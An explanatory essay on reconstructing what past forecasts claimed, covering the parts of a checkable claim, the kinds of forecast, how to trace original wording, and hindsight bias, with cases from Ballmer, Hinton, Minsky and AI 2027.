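# How to Establish What a Past Forecast Actually Claimed

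## What a forecast must state before it can be checked

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with or without a probability. People go back to old forecasts in climate science, epidemiology, business and artificial intelligence to settle who foresaw what. They can agree about what happened and still disagree about what the forecaster claimed.

In January 2026 newspapers reported a delay in the prediction made by *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about runaway AI development. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the forecast date for AI to code autonomously had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's response, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, said that the reports had compared different quantities. Each side could cite a published number,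 and whether the forecast had slipped, and how far, depends on what "2027" originally meant.

### The parts of a checkable claim

Anyone who wants to check a forecast needs to know the event as its author defined it, the date by which it was meant to happen, the probability, any conditions, who made the forecast, and when. Few old texts supply all of these. In an invented example, a hospital consultant at a conference points to a slide of a chest X-ray and says, "Machines will do this by 2040."

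"This" could mean that a program matches radiologists on a set of old films in a laboratory, that one hospital lets a program report on films with no doctor checking, or that most of the world's chest films never reach a radiologist. The first could happen decades before the last, and the consultant's critics and admirers will each pick the reading that suits them. Decision analysts check for this kind of ambiguity with the clarity test. They imagine a clairvoyant who can look up any future fact or measurement but has no judgement of her own, and they ask whether she could tell them if the event had happened without first asking what they meant. Here she would have to ask which machines, how well, and where. Weather forecasters work to the same standard. Training slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, tie a probability forecast to a "specific, completely defined event", and their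 example gives a 0.95 probability of precipitation in Helsinki from 6am to 6pm.

The consultant at least gave a year. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in a passage from *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib (2015), call forecasts without a time frame absurd and say that forecasters routinely make them. But "by 2040" could mean by the last day of 2039 or by the last day of 2040, and it sets no earliest date. If machines do the job in 2027, the forecast was right if the consultant meant "at some point before 2040" but wrong by thirteen years if the consultant meant "around 2040".

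The word "will" sounds certain, but people also use it for events they think are somewhat more likely than not. A speaker who wants the audience to prepare may use it for an event she thinks has a one-in-three chance of happening.

A quotation can leave out a condition that the forecast depends on. Suppose a consultant gave a 90% chance that machines would do a job, but her previous sentence limited this to the case where regulators allowed it. If she thought approval was 40% likely and saw no chance without it, her overall probability was 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. A critic who quotes the 90% without the condition attributes to her a probability two and a half times as high as the one she held.

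A forecast's source and date also matter. The speaker may have been giving her own view or reading out the claim of the manufacturer whose slide she had borrowed, or a reporter may have tidied up something vaguer. The same sentence would have been bold in 1995 but little more than a report of current events in 2038. Forecasters also change their estimates. The AI Futures Project has tracked the year by which Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thought human-level AI was 50% likely. In 2021 his estimate was 2060, in July 2022 it was about 2050, in January 2024 it was 2038, and in December 2024 it was 2032. "Lifland expects it around 2050" was therefore accurate for only part of that time and was otherwise off by a decade or more.

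With the gaps filled in, the consultant's sentence might read, "In May 2012 she gave an even chance that, before 1 January 2041, at least one hospital would report on chest X-rays with no doctor checking them." It might equally read, "In May 2012 she passed on a manufacturer's claim that, if regulators everywhere approved, machines would certainly read most of the world's chest films by the end of 2039." Suppose that one hospital starts reporting on chest X-rays without a doctor's check in 2035, and regulators elsewhere refuse approval. On the first version, the event she gave an even chance has happened. On the second, the claim was the manufacturer's rather than hers, and it remains untested because regulators did not all approve.

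Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* fills in the gaps in a real forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The essay, which considers the forecast very unlikely to come true, first specifies what would count as fulfilling it. It starts from a description by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and derives things an observer could look for, chiefly whether AI can carry out virtually all AI research and development without human help. It sets the cut-off at the start of July 2027, though a reader who took "early 2027" to end in March would be checking a slightly different claim. Anthropic's wording about probability was inconsistent, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% and "could" suggests less,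 so the essay settles on about 50%. It attributes the forecast to the company, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, but not to the staff at large. These readings are inferences, and the essay asks for corrections.

### Kinds of claim

A single number, such as a life expectancy, can leave out how widely outcomes vary. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives a woman of exactly 53 a remaining life expectancy of 30.08 years. This is an average, not a prediction that she will die in year 30. By arithmetic from the same table, only about 3.3% of such women die in that year, and about 57% outlive it.

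"Thirty years" is a point forecast, a single number or date with no indication of spread. The number alone does not show which feature of the forecaster's beliefs it reports. An interval forecast gives a range, ideally with the probability that the truth falls inside it. For this woman, the middle 80% of the possibilities runs from about 14 to 43 years.

The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. For her it lies about 32 years off. The most likely year, which statisticians call the mode, is the single year with the highest probability, and that probability may still be low. Hers is the 36th year, at about 4.1%. The mean date is the average of all the possible dates, each weighted by its probability, and in her case it is the 30 years of the official figure. Deaths in middle age pull her mean below her median, whereas in forecasts of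 an invention a long tail of late arrivals usually drags the mean the other way. (A forecaster who allows any chance that the invention never comes has no finite mean date at all.)

Three competent actuaries using the same table could therefore answer "when?" with 30, 32 and 36 years without disagreeing about anything. The best answer depends on how the questioner penalises a miss. If the penalty is the square of the error, the mean is best. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, the median is best, because moving the answer slightly later reduces the error if the event comes after it and increases the error if the event comes before it, and these effects balance only where the two cases are equally likely. If only the exact year counts, the mode is best.

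*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how misleading an error measure can be when it doesn't match the quantity being forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process behind the prices reported the true mean each day, a "pessimist" always said 0.05, and an "optimist" always said 5. The statistician easily had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist came first when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. The statistician lost on absolute error because that measure favors forecasts of the median, and the prices were so skewed that their median was less than half the mean she reported. Once she knew the measure and reported the median, her absolute error fell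 to 0.86.

Forecasters seldom receive such guidance. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people asked for their "best prediction" are not told what "best" means, so some may report means and others medians or modes. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) notes that users of forecasts commonly assume a mean, and proposes a way to infer which measure a forecaster reported from a series of past forecasts and their outcomes. The method suits a bank that forecasts inflation every quarter. It can't be applied to someone's single forecast of the year a one-time event would happen, because there is no series to analyze, so that forecast has to be interpreted from its wording.

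A conditional forecast is a claim about what happens if a stated condition holds, with no claim that the condition will hold. In the life table, a woman who reaches 80 has 9.5 years left on average, but that doesn't mean a woman of 53 will reach 80. *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer from the US severe-storms laboratory (NSSL), describes how weather forecasters routinely reason this way. If a front arrives by a certain hour with enough moisture near it, for example, a given kind of weather becomes more likely.

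A projection is the output of a model under chosen assumptions about its inputs. The glossary in *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, from the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), distinguishes a projection from a prediction because the projection's assumptions may or may not come true. The life expectancy of 30 years is a projection. The Social Security Administration calculates it by assuming that death rates will stay at their 2022 level for the rest of the woman's life. If medicine improves, women her age will live longer than that on average.

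A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, written to explore that future whether or not its author thinks it likely. A family that plans on a mother retiring at 67, moving in with a daughter at 80 and dying at 90 has a scenario. Climate scientists use the word strictly: scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts" in the IPCC's *AR6 SYR Annex I*. Others use it more loosely. *AI 2027* called itself a scenario that represented "our best guess", in a summary that Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, copied there. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The label alone does not show how far an author believed the story, so a reader has to check the surrounding text.

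### What each kind can be wrong about

Meteorologists who specialise in checking forecasts compare a forecast to an experiment, which is incomplete until the result is known. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from their international working group, adds that different types of forecast need somewhat different methods. A single result can show far more about some types of forecast than about others.

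A single outcome can prove a prediction wrong if its author was certain of it. Suppose a consultant said that at least one hospital would certainly turn over the reading of its X-rays to machines before 2041. If no hospital has done so by then, she was wrong, and no further evidence is needed.

Probability forecasts are much harder to prove wrong. In *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, Ebert (2007) asked a workshop whether a forecast of an 80% chance of rain was good if it then rained, with the choices yes, no and don't know. "Don't know" is the defensible answer, because it would also rain quite often if the chance were 50%. One wet day favours the 80% forecast over a 50% forecast by only 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence. If eight of ten such days were wet, the evidence would favour the 80% forecasts by about 7 to 1. A single probability forecast therefore cannot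 be tested the way a long run can, unless it is close to 0% or 100%.

A median date gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then, so it will pass without the event half the time even if the forecaster's beliefs were as good as anyone's could be. Redwood Research grants this to Anthropic in advance, saying that if powerful AI has not appeared by the cut-off, that failure alone should not change anyone's views much, though the people who made the prediction should admit that it failed. A miss proves even less when the forecast gives a most likely year. The best possible choice of year for the woman of 53 will be wrong about 96 times in 100, so her not dying in the 36th year does not show a fault in the table. An 80% interval should miss one time in five. Intervals that miss half the time are too narrow, and intervals that never miss are probably too wide to be useful.

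A conditional forecast fails only if its condition holds and the predicted result does not follow. If regulators never approve the machines, the consultant's claim about what would follow approval counts as neither a hit nor a miss. Similarly, a projection can miss because its inputs differed from those assumed, even if the model was sound. It can also land on the right number because two errors cancelled. Scenarios are almost bound to be wrong somewhere. Ten independent details, each 80% likely, all come true only about 11% of the time, so one wrong detail is weak evidence about the author's judgement. A critic can learn more from the chain of causes, or from the author's estimate of how likely the whole scenario was.

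### The order of work

The order of the steps matters because an early error spoils the later ones. The first step is to find the original words and their date, since a paraphrase may have dropped an "if" or changed "could" to "will". Even the forecaster's own memory is no substitute, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it was, or how likely it had been judged to be. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The next step is to classify the claim, and the one after that is to convert it into an event, a date, a probability and a condition. Someone who converts the claim before classifying it will end up attaching a probability to a story whose author never offered one. The converted claim is then tested against what happened. Credit or blame comes last because it depends on both how risky the claim was and whether it came true.

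## Finding the original wording and its date

A researcher can find the original wording by tracing the quotation back through earlier copies to a text, recording or report from the time of the statement. Famous predictions tend to lose words as people repeat them, often the words that limited the claim, so the top web search result is usually a poor copy. Searching for a distinctive phrase in sources from the few weeks after the supposed date tends to turn up better copies.

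The next step is to read the sentences on either side of the forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the sources of many early AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that this context changed the meaning of one of the most famous. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Simon began that sentence with the word "Technologically", and in the next he listed the jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including operating earth-moving equipment and some kinds of service work. He was describing what machines would be able to do, and he expected people to go on working.

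The date must be that of the original statement, not a later copy. Simon predicted in 1960 that such machines would exist within twenty years, which means by 1980. American Heritage (2001) gave the date as 1985, and someone seems to have counted from 1965. Reprints, late uploads of conference videos and "updated" stamps on web pages can cause similar mistakes.

Web pages are harder to check because their owners can edit them without telling anyone. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated captures of many pages, so a careful reader compares the live page with the capture closest to the day of publication and writes down both dates. This matters even when the changes are well meant, as when *AI 2027* later gained an explanatory paragraph in its foreword. If the first capture was made a year after publication, it establishes the wording only on the date of the capture, and quotations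 that other people copied out in the first days are better evidence of the original. Muehlhauser gives an archived copy beside most of the sources he lists, so readers can see the versions he used.

It also helps to collect what the same person said elsewhere in the same months. If they gave the same number to two different audiences, it was probably not a slip. Failed searches are worth recording too, because otherwise the next person can't tell whether no earlier version exists or nobody looked for one. For example, Muehlhauser searched for the earliest appearance of a quip by John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that intelligent machines might take "four to 400 years", and reported that he found no version of it before 1977.

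Copies of a forecast often disagree. The best evidence is a dated original published by the forecaster, because it establishes both the wording and the date, and the forecaster chose to stand behind it. A recording or full transcript comes next. A recording captures the wording just as reliably, but people speak more loosely than they write, and clips often circulate without a date. A report written at the time ranks below that, and a later paraphrase lower still. Recollection comes last, including the forecaster's own, because of hindsight bias. This order is only a default, because a careless report from the right week can be less reliable than a careful paraphrase written decades later.

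### Ballmer on the iPhone

Fortune (2017) marked the iPhone's tenth anniversary with a list of old quotations about it. In one from April 2007, two months before the phone went on sale, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was "no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share". The quotation ended after he repeated "No chance". Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008) had mocked the same remark but also printed what he said next.

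Ballmer then called the iPhone "a $500 subsidized item" and conceded, "They may make a lot of money." He said that, of "the 1.3 billion phones that get sold", he would rather have Microsoft's software in "60% or 70% or 80% of them" than have the "2% or 3%, which is what Apple might get".

Several people copied out this passage within days. MacRumors' *Ballmer on iPhone Marketshare* (2007) quoted it on 30 April, Theaetetus's *Microsoft CEO Claims iPhone Will Be Bust*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, did so on 1 May, and Gruber (2007) put it on his blog the same month. The copies match, except that Gruber writes "percent" instead of "%". He adds that Ballmer was speaking in an on-stage interview with David Lieberman of USA Today at an event called the CEO Forum. The matching copies are good evidence of what USA Today published, but they can't show whether the newspaper had trimmed what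 Ballmer said on stage, since they presumably all come from the same article.

The date is almost as certain. In 2008 Fortune gave it as 30 April, and in 2017 as 29 April. The blog regex.info links to the USA Today article, whose address contains the date 2007-04-29. That is the article's date, so the interview took place that day or a little before.

Just before the famous line, Ballmer had asked whether he would "trade 96% of the market for 4% of the market". TechRadar's *Ballmer*, a report from the time, presented this as a remark about the iPhone. But two remarks later, he said Microsoft would now "get a chance to go through this again in phones and music players". The word "again" means that the 96% referred to another market, presumably personal computers, where Windows had a far larger share than the Mac. He expected the same in phones, with Microsoft's software on most of them and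 Apple making good money from a small share. TechRadar's headline nevertheless had Ballmer predicting a "massive flop", and Slashdot's a "bust".

Later copies are worse. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by former Microsoft CEO Steve Ballmer* puts "no chance" right after sentences about Apple selling no phones yet and soon having the most expensive one on the market. Those sentences don't appear in 2007 copies of the April passage. MacDailyNews' *The rise and fall of Windows Mobile under outgoing CEO Steve Ballmer* (2013) traces the remark about the most expensive phone to a CNBC interview in January 2007. The TechRadar article apparently combines two interviews from three months apart into one speech, and it leaves out the 2% or 3%.

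In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner use the remark to show how much depends on undefined words. They ask what Ballmer meant by "significant" and which market he had in mind. According to Shortform's summary of the book, the iPhone had 42% of the US smartphone market, which would make him laughably wrong, but only 6% of the world market for all mobile phones, which Tetlock and Gardner consider far from significant.

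The full passage largely settles which of these he meant. Ballmer referred to 1.3 billion phones sold a year, which is too many for the United States alone, so he was talking about the share of all phones sold worldwide. By that measure his figure was too low, though not absurdly so. regex.info's *Balmer's "There's no chance..." Quote* (2011) put the iPhone at 4.3% of handsets worldwide, and the later 6% is two to three times his figure. He didn't say what share would count as "significant", and he set no date.

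Every other choice of market makes Ballmer's forecast look worse. Engadget's *In 2011, Gartner made this hilarious prediction about the iPhone* (January 2015) put Apple's system at 11.7% of smartphones. According to regex.info, the iPhone had about a quarter of the US smartphone market by early 2011. Park (2007), in *In your face Steve Ballmer*, reported that it had overtaken Windows Mobile in the US in its first full quarter on sale.

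Measuring market share by revenue would give another answer. Suppose, for illustration, that iPhones sold for $500 and all other phones for an average of $150. A 4.3% share of handsets would then have given Apple about 13% of phone revenue. But Ballmer had allowed for Apple making a lot of money, so a critic who grades him on revenue is grading a claim he didn't make.

The part of Ballmer's comparison that people usually leave out, about Microsoft's own share, has aged worst. By 2013, according to MacDailyNews, Windows Phone ran on 3.7% of the world's smartphones. But Ballmer had said only that he would *prefer* a share of 60% or more, which is a hope and not a forecast. Shortform adds that in 2009 he admitted having seriously underestimated the iPhone. That admission is consistent with his having predicted a 2% or 3% share for it, and it doesn't show that he was talking about American smartphones.

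### Hinton on radiologists

Readers can settle most questions about the wording of Geoffrey Hinton's remark by watching a video of it. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the remark in 2016 at a conference that Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Gans, who was there, links to the recording and recalls that nobody on stage challenged Hinton.

The fullest written version of Hinton's remarks is in *Is the Singularity Near*, a page on a website about MRI scanning. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, since the software would build up far more experience than any doctor could. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists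 already." He also mentioned having said this at a hospital before the conference, so anyone who wants his earliest wording would have to trace that occasion.

People who quote Hinton's forecast often leave out the ten years. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, quotes only the five years and gives 2021 as the predicted date. Can Robots Take My Job's *Hinton Predicts AI Will Replace 'Many, Many Jobs' in 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that radiologists would be "obsolete in 5 years", which matches no other version of the remark. But in a magazine interview that someone copied into a forum on the radiology site AuntMinnie, Hinton again said five years and added that it might be ten. The second number was part of his view, and including it moves the forecast's outer limit from 2021 to late 2026.

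It is harder to settle what Hinton predicted would happen by then. "Do better than radiologists" is a claim about performance, and Gans takes care to separate it from "stop training radiologists," which is advice. But critics had a reason to connect the prediction with jobs. The advice relies on an unstated forecast about employment, because it makes sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. Hinton's comment that there were already "plenty" also suggests that he expected the existing ones to be enough even if the software took ten years.

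Retellings usually merge the claim about performance with the claim about jobs. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic remembered Hinton predicting that the job would be obsolete by now. Big Technology titled its June 2026 interview with Hinton *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. Boys Who Cried AI quotes the sentence about doing better, then marks it wrong because the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown. That growth can't refute a claim about performance, because software could read every scan better than a doctor while hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Hospitals might still need them because the law required a doctor's signature or because, as a commenter pointed out in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, radiologists also perform image-guided surgery.

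As a forecast about jobs, the remark has failed badly. A May 2025 New York Times article, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported that radiologists were still in high demand and that the American College of Radiology expected their numbers to grow steadily through 2055. The advice also did some damage. The New Republic's resident knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like this one.

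Hinton commented on the performance claim in the same New York Times article. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports him as saying that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The report itself overstates the original as a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists can do. A forecaster's account of what he meant nine years ago is weak evidence, particularly when it narrows a claim that has embarrassed him. Here it is believable, because the reason he gave in 2016, that the software would gain more experience, fits reading scans far better than talking to patients or operating on them. He still concedes that he got the timing wrong, even for the narrower claim.

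That concession is fair evidence that the five-year date passed without the event, even on the reading that favours him. When he made it, the ten-year limit was still more than a year away. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI was by then making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". That describes doctors working with software, whereas in 2016 he had said the software would beat the doctors. Judging that claim properly requires comparing the two on the same scans, but Hinton never specified which scans, which doctors or what counted as better.

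### Minsky in *Life* magazine

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT had recently given him a forecast "with quiet certitude". Minsky supposedly said that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Other researchers told Darrach that the timetable might be "somewhat wishful", and commonly asked for 15 years instead.

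The sentence is now a standard example of early AI hype, and some retellings change it slightly. *This week in The History of AI* drops a word and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Even Muehlhauser's careful transcription has "able to educate" where *Life* printed "begin to educate". *American Heritage* changed another line from the article more seriously. *Life* quoted Minsky as saying of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *American Heritage* dated the line to 1967 and made it a prediction that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". The copies of the three-to-eight-year prediction all go back to Darrach, so their number doesn't make it more likely that Minsky said it.

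Minsky said he never made the forecast. Muehlhauser cites two historians of AI. Pamela McCorduck wrote that Minsky responded with a long rebuttal denying the quotations. Daniel Crevier wrote that Minsky "vehemently denied" this one when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy's range of four to four hundred years.

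How much weight a denial deserves depends on when it was made, how specific it was and how strong the contrary evidence is. It deserves none against a recording. Minsky's protest in 1970 deserves real weight because the forecast had not yet failed, so he was not trying to escape a bad result, though he may have regretted a boast once his colleagues had read it. The 1997 interview came nearly two decades after the eight years had ended and is much weaker evidence, especially of what he used to believe. Muehlhauser could find no sign of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range before 1981.

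Darrach's reliability matters more. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the robot's name throughout. He described the robot as ready to roam the moon for months, but according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor. His article opens with an eyewitness account of the robot pushing a ramp into place and driving up it, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

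Minsky may still have said it. A reporter who gets names wrong can still take down a sentence correctly, and Minsky was an optimist. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". The rebuttal might help, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. Without it, nobody can tell whether Minsky rejected the whole sentence, rejected only the dates, or objected that one of his qualifications had been left out.

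An honest entry in a collection of forecasts might read: "Attributed to Minsky by Brad Darrach, *Life*, 20 November 1970. Minsky disputed it, in writing at the time according to two later histories and again in an interview published in 1997. No recording known; text of the rebuttal not located as of 2016. Unresolved." Boys Who Cried AI instead lists the sentence as Minsky's prediction, due in 1978, and marks it incorrect. Anyone who calculates how often AI researchers have been wrong should report the result both with and without it. A critic who wants an overoptimistic forecast from Minsky can instead cite what he wrote under his own name in 1967, that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

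## Why a forecaster's recollection is not enough

Minsky had a reputation to protect when he described his old views in 1997. Hindsight bias also affects people with nothing at stake, as two psychologists found in 1972 when they tested students in Israel. *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, 2016) credits their study and another by one of the pair with launching scientific research on the subject.

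### Nixon's trips to China and the USSR

President Nixon went to China in February 1972 and to the Soviet Union in May. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) used the trips to test memory, as they describe in *I Knew It Would Happen*, a technical report that preceded their better-known 1975 journal article. They gave students a list of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip and asked for the probability of each, from 0 to 100%. The China list included Nixon meeting Mao at least once, Nixon declaring the trip a success, and the United States opening a permanent mission in Peking without granting diplomatic recognition. The Soviet list included a joint space programme and the arrest of Soviet Jews who tried to speak to Nixon.

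The students didn't know there would be a second session. After the trip, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to fill in the same questionnaire again with the numbers they had given before. Students who couldn't remember a number were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The outcomes were in a different order this time, so students couldn't rely on remembering, for example, that their last three answers had been zeros. Fischhoff and Beyth asked which of the events had happened only after the students had finished. The students often disagreed with one another and with the press about this, so the analysis sorts events by what each student believed.

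Of the students who had made predictions, 53% were in class for the second session. Fischhoff and Beyth mailed the questionnaires to absentees who had left an address, and those who replied became Group V.

| Group | Trip | Predicted (1972) | Recalled (1972) | Students at recall | Mostly recalled higher, for events believed to have happened | Mostly recalled lower, for events believed not to have happened |
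|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | China | 20 February | 5 March | 26 | 71% | 65% |
| II | China | 20 February | 11 June | 41 | 81% | 41% |
| III | USSR | 23 May | 6 June | 26 | 64% | 62% |
| IV | USSR | 20 February | 11 June | 41 | 86% | 38% |
| V | USSR | 20 February | about 15 October | 23 | 85% | 71% |

Groups II and IV are the same 41 students answering about different trips. For Group I, the report gives 26 students in one place and 29 in another. The percentages are of students, not answers. For each student, Fischhoff and Beyth compared the number of answers that moved towards the believed outcome with the number that moved away from it. If the errors were random, about half the students would have more answers that moved towards the outcome than away from it.

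For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly recalled higher probabilities than they had given. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly recalled lower ones, a share that could easily arise by chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people pay less attention to things that don't happen. They add that Nixon's trips produced less than many observers had expected, so some students may have remembered being surprised.

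The bias seemed to become more common with delay for events that students believed had happened. It appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and in about 84% after a delay reported as three to six months, although the report's own dates put Group V's delay at nearly eight months. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events that students believed had not happened, the share fell from 64% to 51%. In a summary for analysts, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence wrongly reported that the bias grew with time for both kinds of event.

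Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical (median) probability that students recalled for each probability they had originally given. For events believed to have happened, in percentage points, it is:

remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

For events that students believed had happened, the line is 54 + 0.37 × original, so a student who had given an event 20% would typically remember about 61%, and one who had given it 50% would remember about 73%. The remembered figure is lower than the original only when the original was above roughly 86%. For events believed not to have happened, the line is 7 + 0.63 × original, so 20% stays at about 20% and 80% falls to about 57%. These lines describe medians, some of which rest on five or fewer judgements, so nobody can use them to work back from one person's remembered 61% to an original 20%.

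Part of the rise from 20% to 61% may have had nothing to do with the news. Students who had forgotten their answer would probably make a new estimate close to most people's, and the events that happened had on the whole been the more likely ones. A student who had given the meeting with Mao an unusually low 20% might therefore have given a higher figure the second time anyway. But Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have said before the trip, and compared their answers with the median of the real predictions for the same event. About two thirds of these students mostly gave figures above that median for events they believed had happened, which one person's unusual first answer can't explain.

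The errors made the students' record look better than it was. The students believed that one in ten of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. When Fischhoff and Beyth used the remembered probabilities instead, very few of the events remembered as below 30% had happened. A forecaster who reviews her own career from memory is likely to overlook similar surprises.

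### Recall and reconstruction

A forecaster asked for an old probability first tries to remember it. If she can't, she has to reconstruct it from what she knows now. Fischhoff and Beyth describe two ways of doing this. She can try to return to her earlier state of mind and estimate again, or she can start from how likely the event seems today and adjust. Either way, her answer tends to stay too close to her present view, because people usually adjust too little.

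Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance and, now that it has happened, she feels it was 80% likely. She knows she was less sure at the time, so she subtracts 30 points and reports 50% in good faith. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that she will also learn the wrong lesson. She may resolve to prepare better for events she rates at 50%, when the event that surprised her was one she had rated at 30%.

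Events look more likely after they happen because the outcome changes how people read the evidence. In *Hindsight* (1974), Fischhoff gives the example of Carl Bowles, a murderer serving a life sentence in Oregon, who escaped while out on an overnight pass. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed he could not be trusted. The same record included his good behaviour as a model prisoner before the escape.

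In a review also called *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs divide the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability ("I knew it would happen"). A dated text can directly refute only a memory distortion. If a forecaster wrote 20% and remembers 60%, the text shows that her memory is wrong. If she says she privately knew all along, no text can prove her wrong, but she is claiming credit for a forecast that nobody can check.

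Motives can distort a recollection in either direction. Roese and Vohs report that people who felt in control of something that went wrong tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, whereas bystanders are more likely to say they just knew. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, for example, showed more hindsight bias after his election defeat in 1999 than his opponents did. An executive may therefore call the failure of her own product unforeseeable, while a commentator who was just as surprised remembers having had doubts. Researchers have also found hindsight bias after neutral and welcome outcomes (Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol, 2024), so it doesn't depend on disappointment.

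### How strong the bias is

Hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The paper estimated that the share of people who would make a different decision because of the bias could be as low as zero and is at most 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar the task is and what kind of outcome information people receive. A forecaster's memory is therefore still useful evidence, but it tends to shift toward what actually happened.

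Recent replications have mostly used a different experiment, from Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975). Readers received a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told some of them how it had ended, but gave most of these a false ending. Being told an ending roughly doubled the odds that readers gave it, whether or not it was true. In a second version, he asked readers who had been given an ending to answer as if they didn't know it, and they still rated it more likely than uninformed readers did. The Gurkha experiment and the one on Nixon's trips are easy to mix up in citations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* pointed out that the post credited the Gurkha experiment to the Nixon paper.

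In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the second version with 890 people and found that those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than those who didn't, by 0.60 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen person who knows the ending will give it the higher rating about two times in three. But Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered replication, concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. These studies asked people to ignore an outcome rather than recall a number they had once written down, so they are only indirect evidence about a forecaster's memory. Still, their mixed results are a reason not to assume that every sample, or every forecaster, will show the bias.

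Hindsight bias is weakest when a remembered probability has little room to shift. Fischhoff and Beyth found the most distortion for events that students had originally placed in the middle of the scale, and less for those near 0% or 100%. According to Roese and Vohs, the bias is also smaller when an outcome has no straightforward explanation. That offers little protection in business or politics, where commentators supply an explanation within hours. It is unclear whether expertise reduces the bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who knew the subject, but a 2004 meta-analysis with more studies and a tighter definition of expertise found no connection.

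### Experts and their defences

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected experts' probability forecasts about world politics over some two decades and went back to the experts once the outcomes were known. Many claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they actually had. According to Collins's notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, this was less common among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one.

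When a result surprised them, foxes adjusted their confidence by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If that amount was a 20-point drop, a fox's confidence would fall by about 12 points and a hedgehog's by about 4.

Experts had explanations for the misses that were too plain to misremember. Tetlock catalogued these explanations as defences. Each is sometimes true, so a critic can't dismiss one merely because it is convenient.

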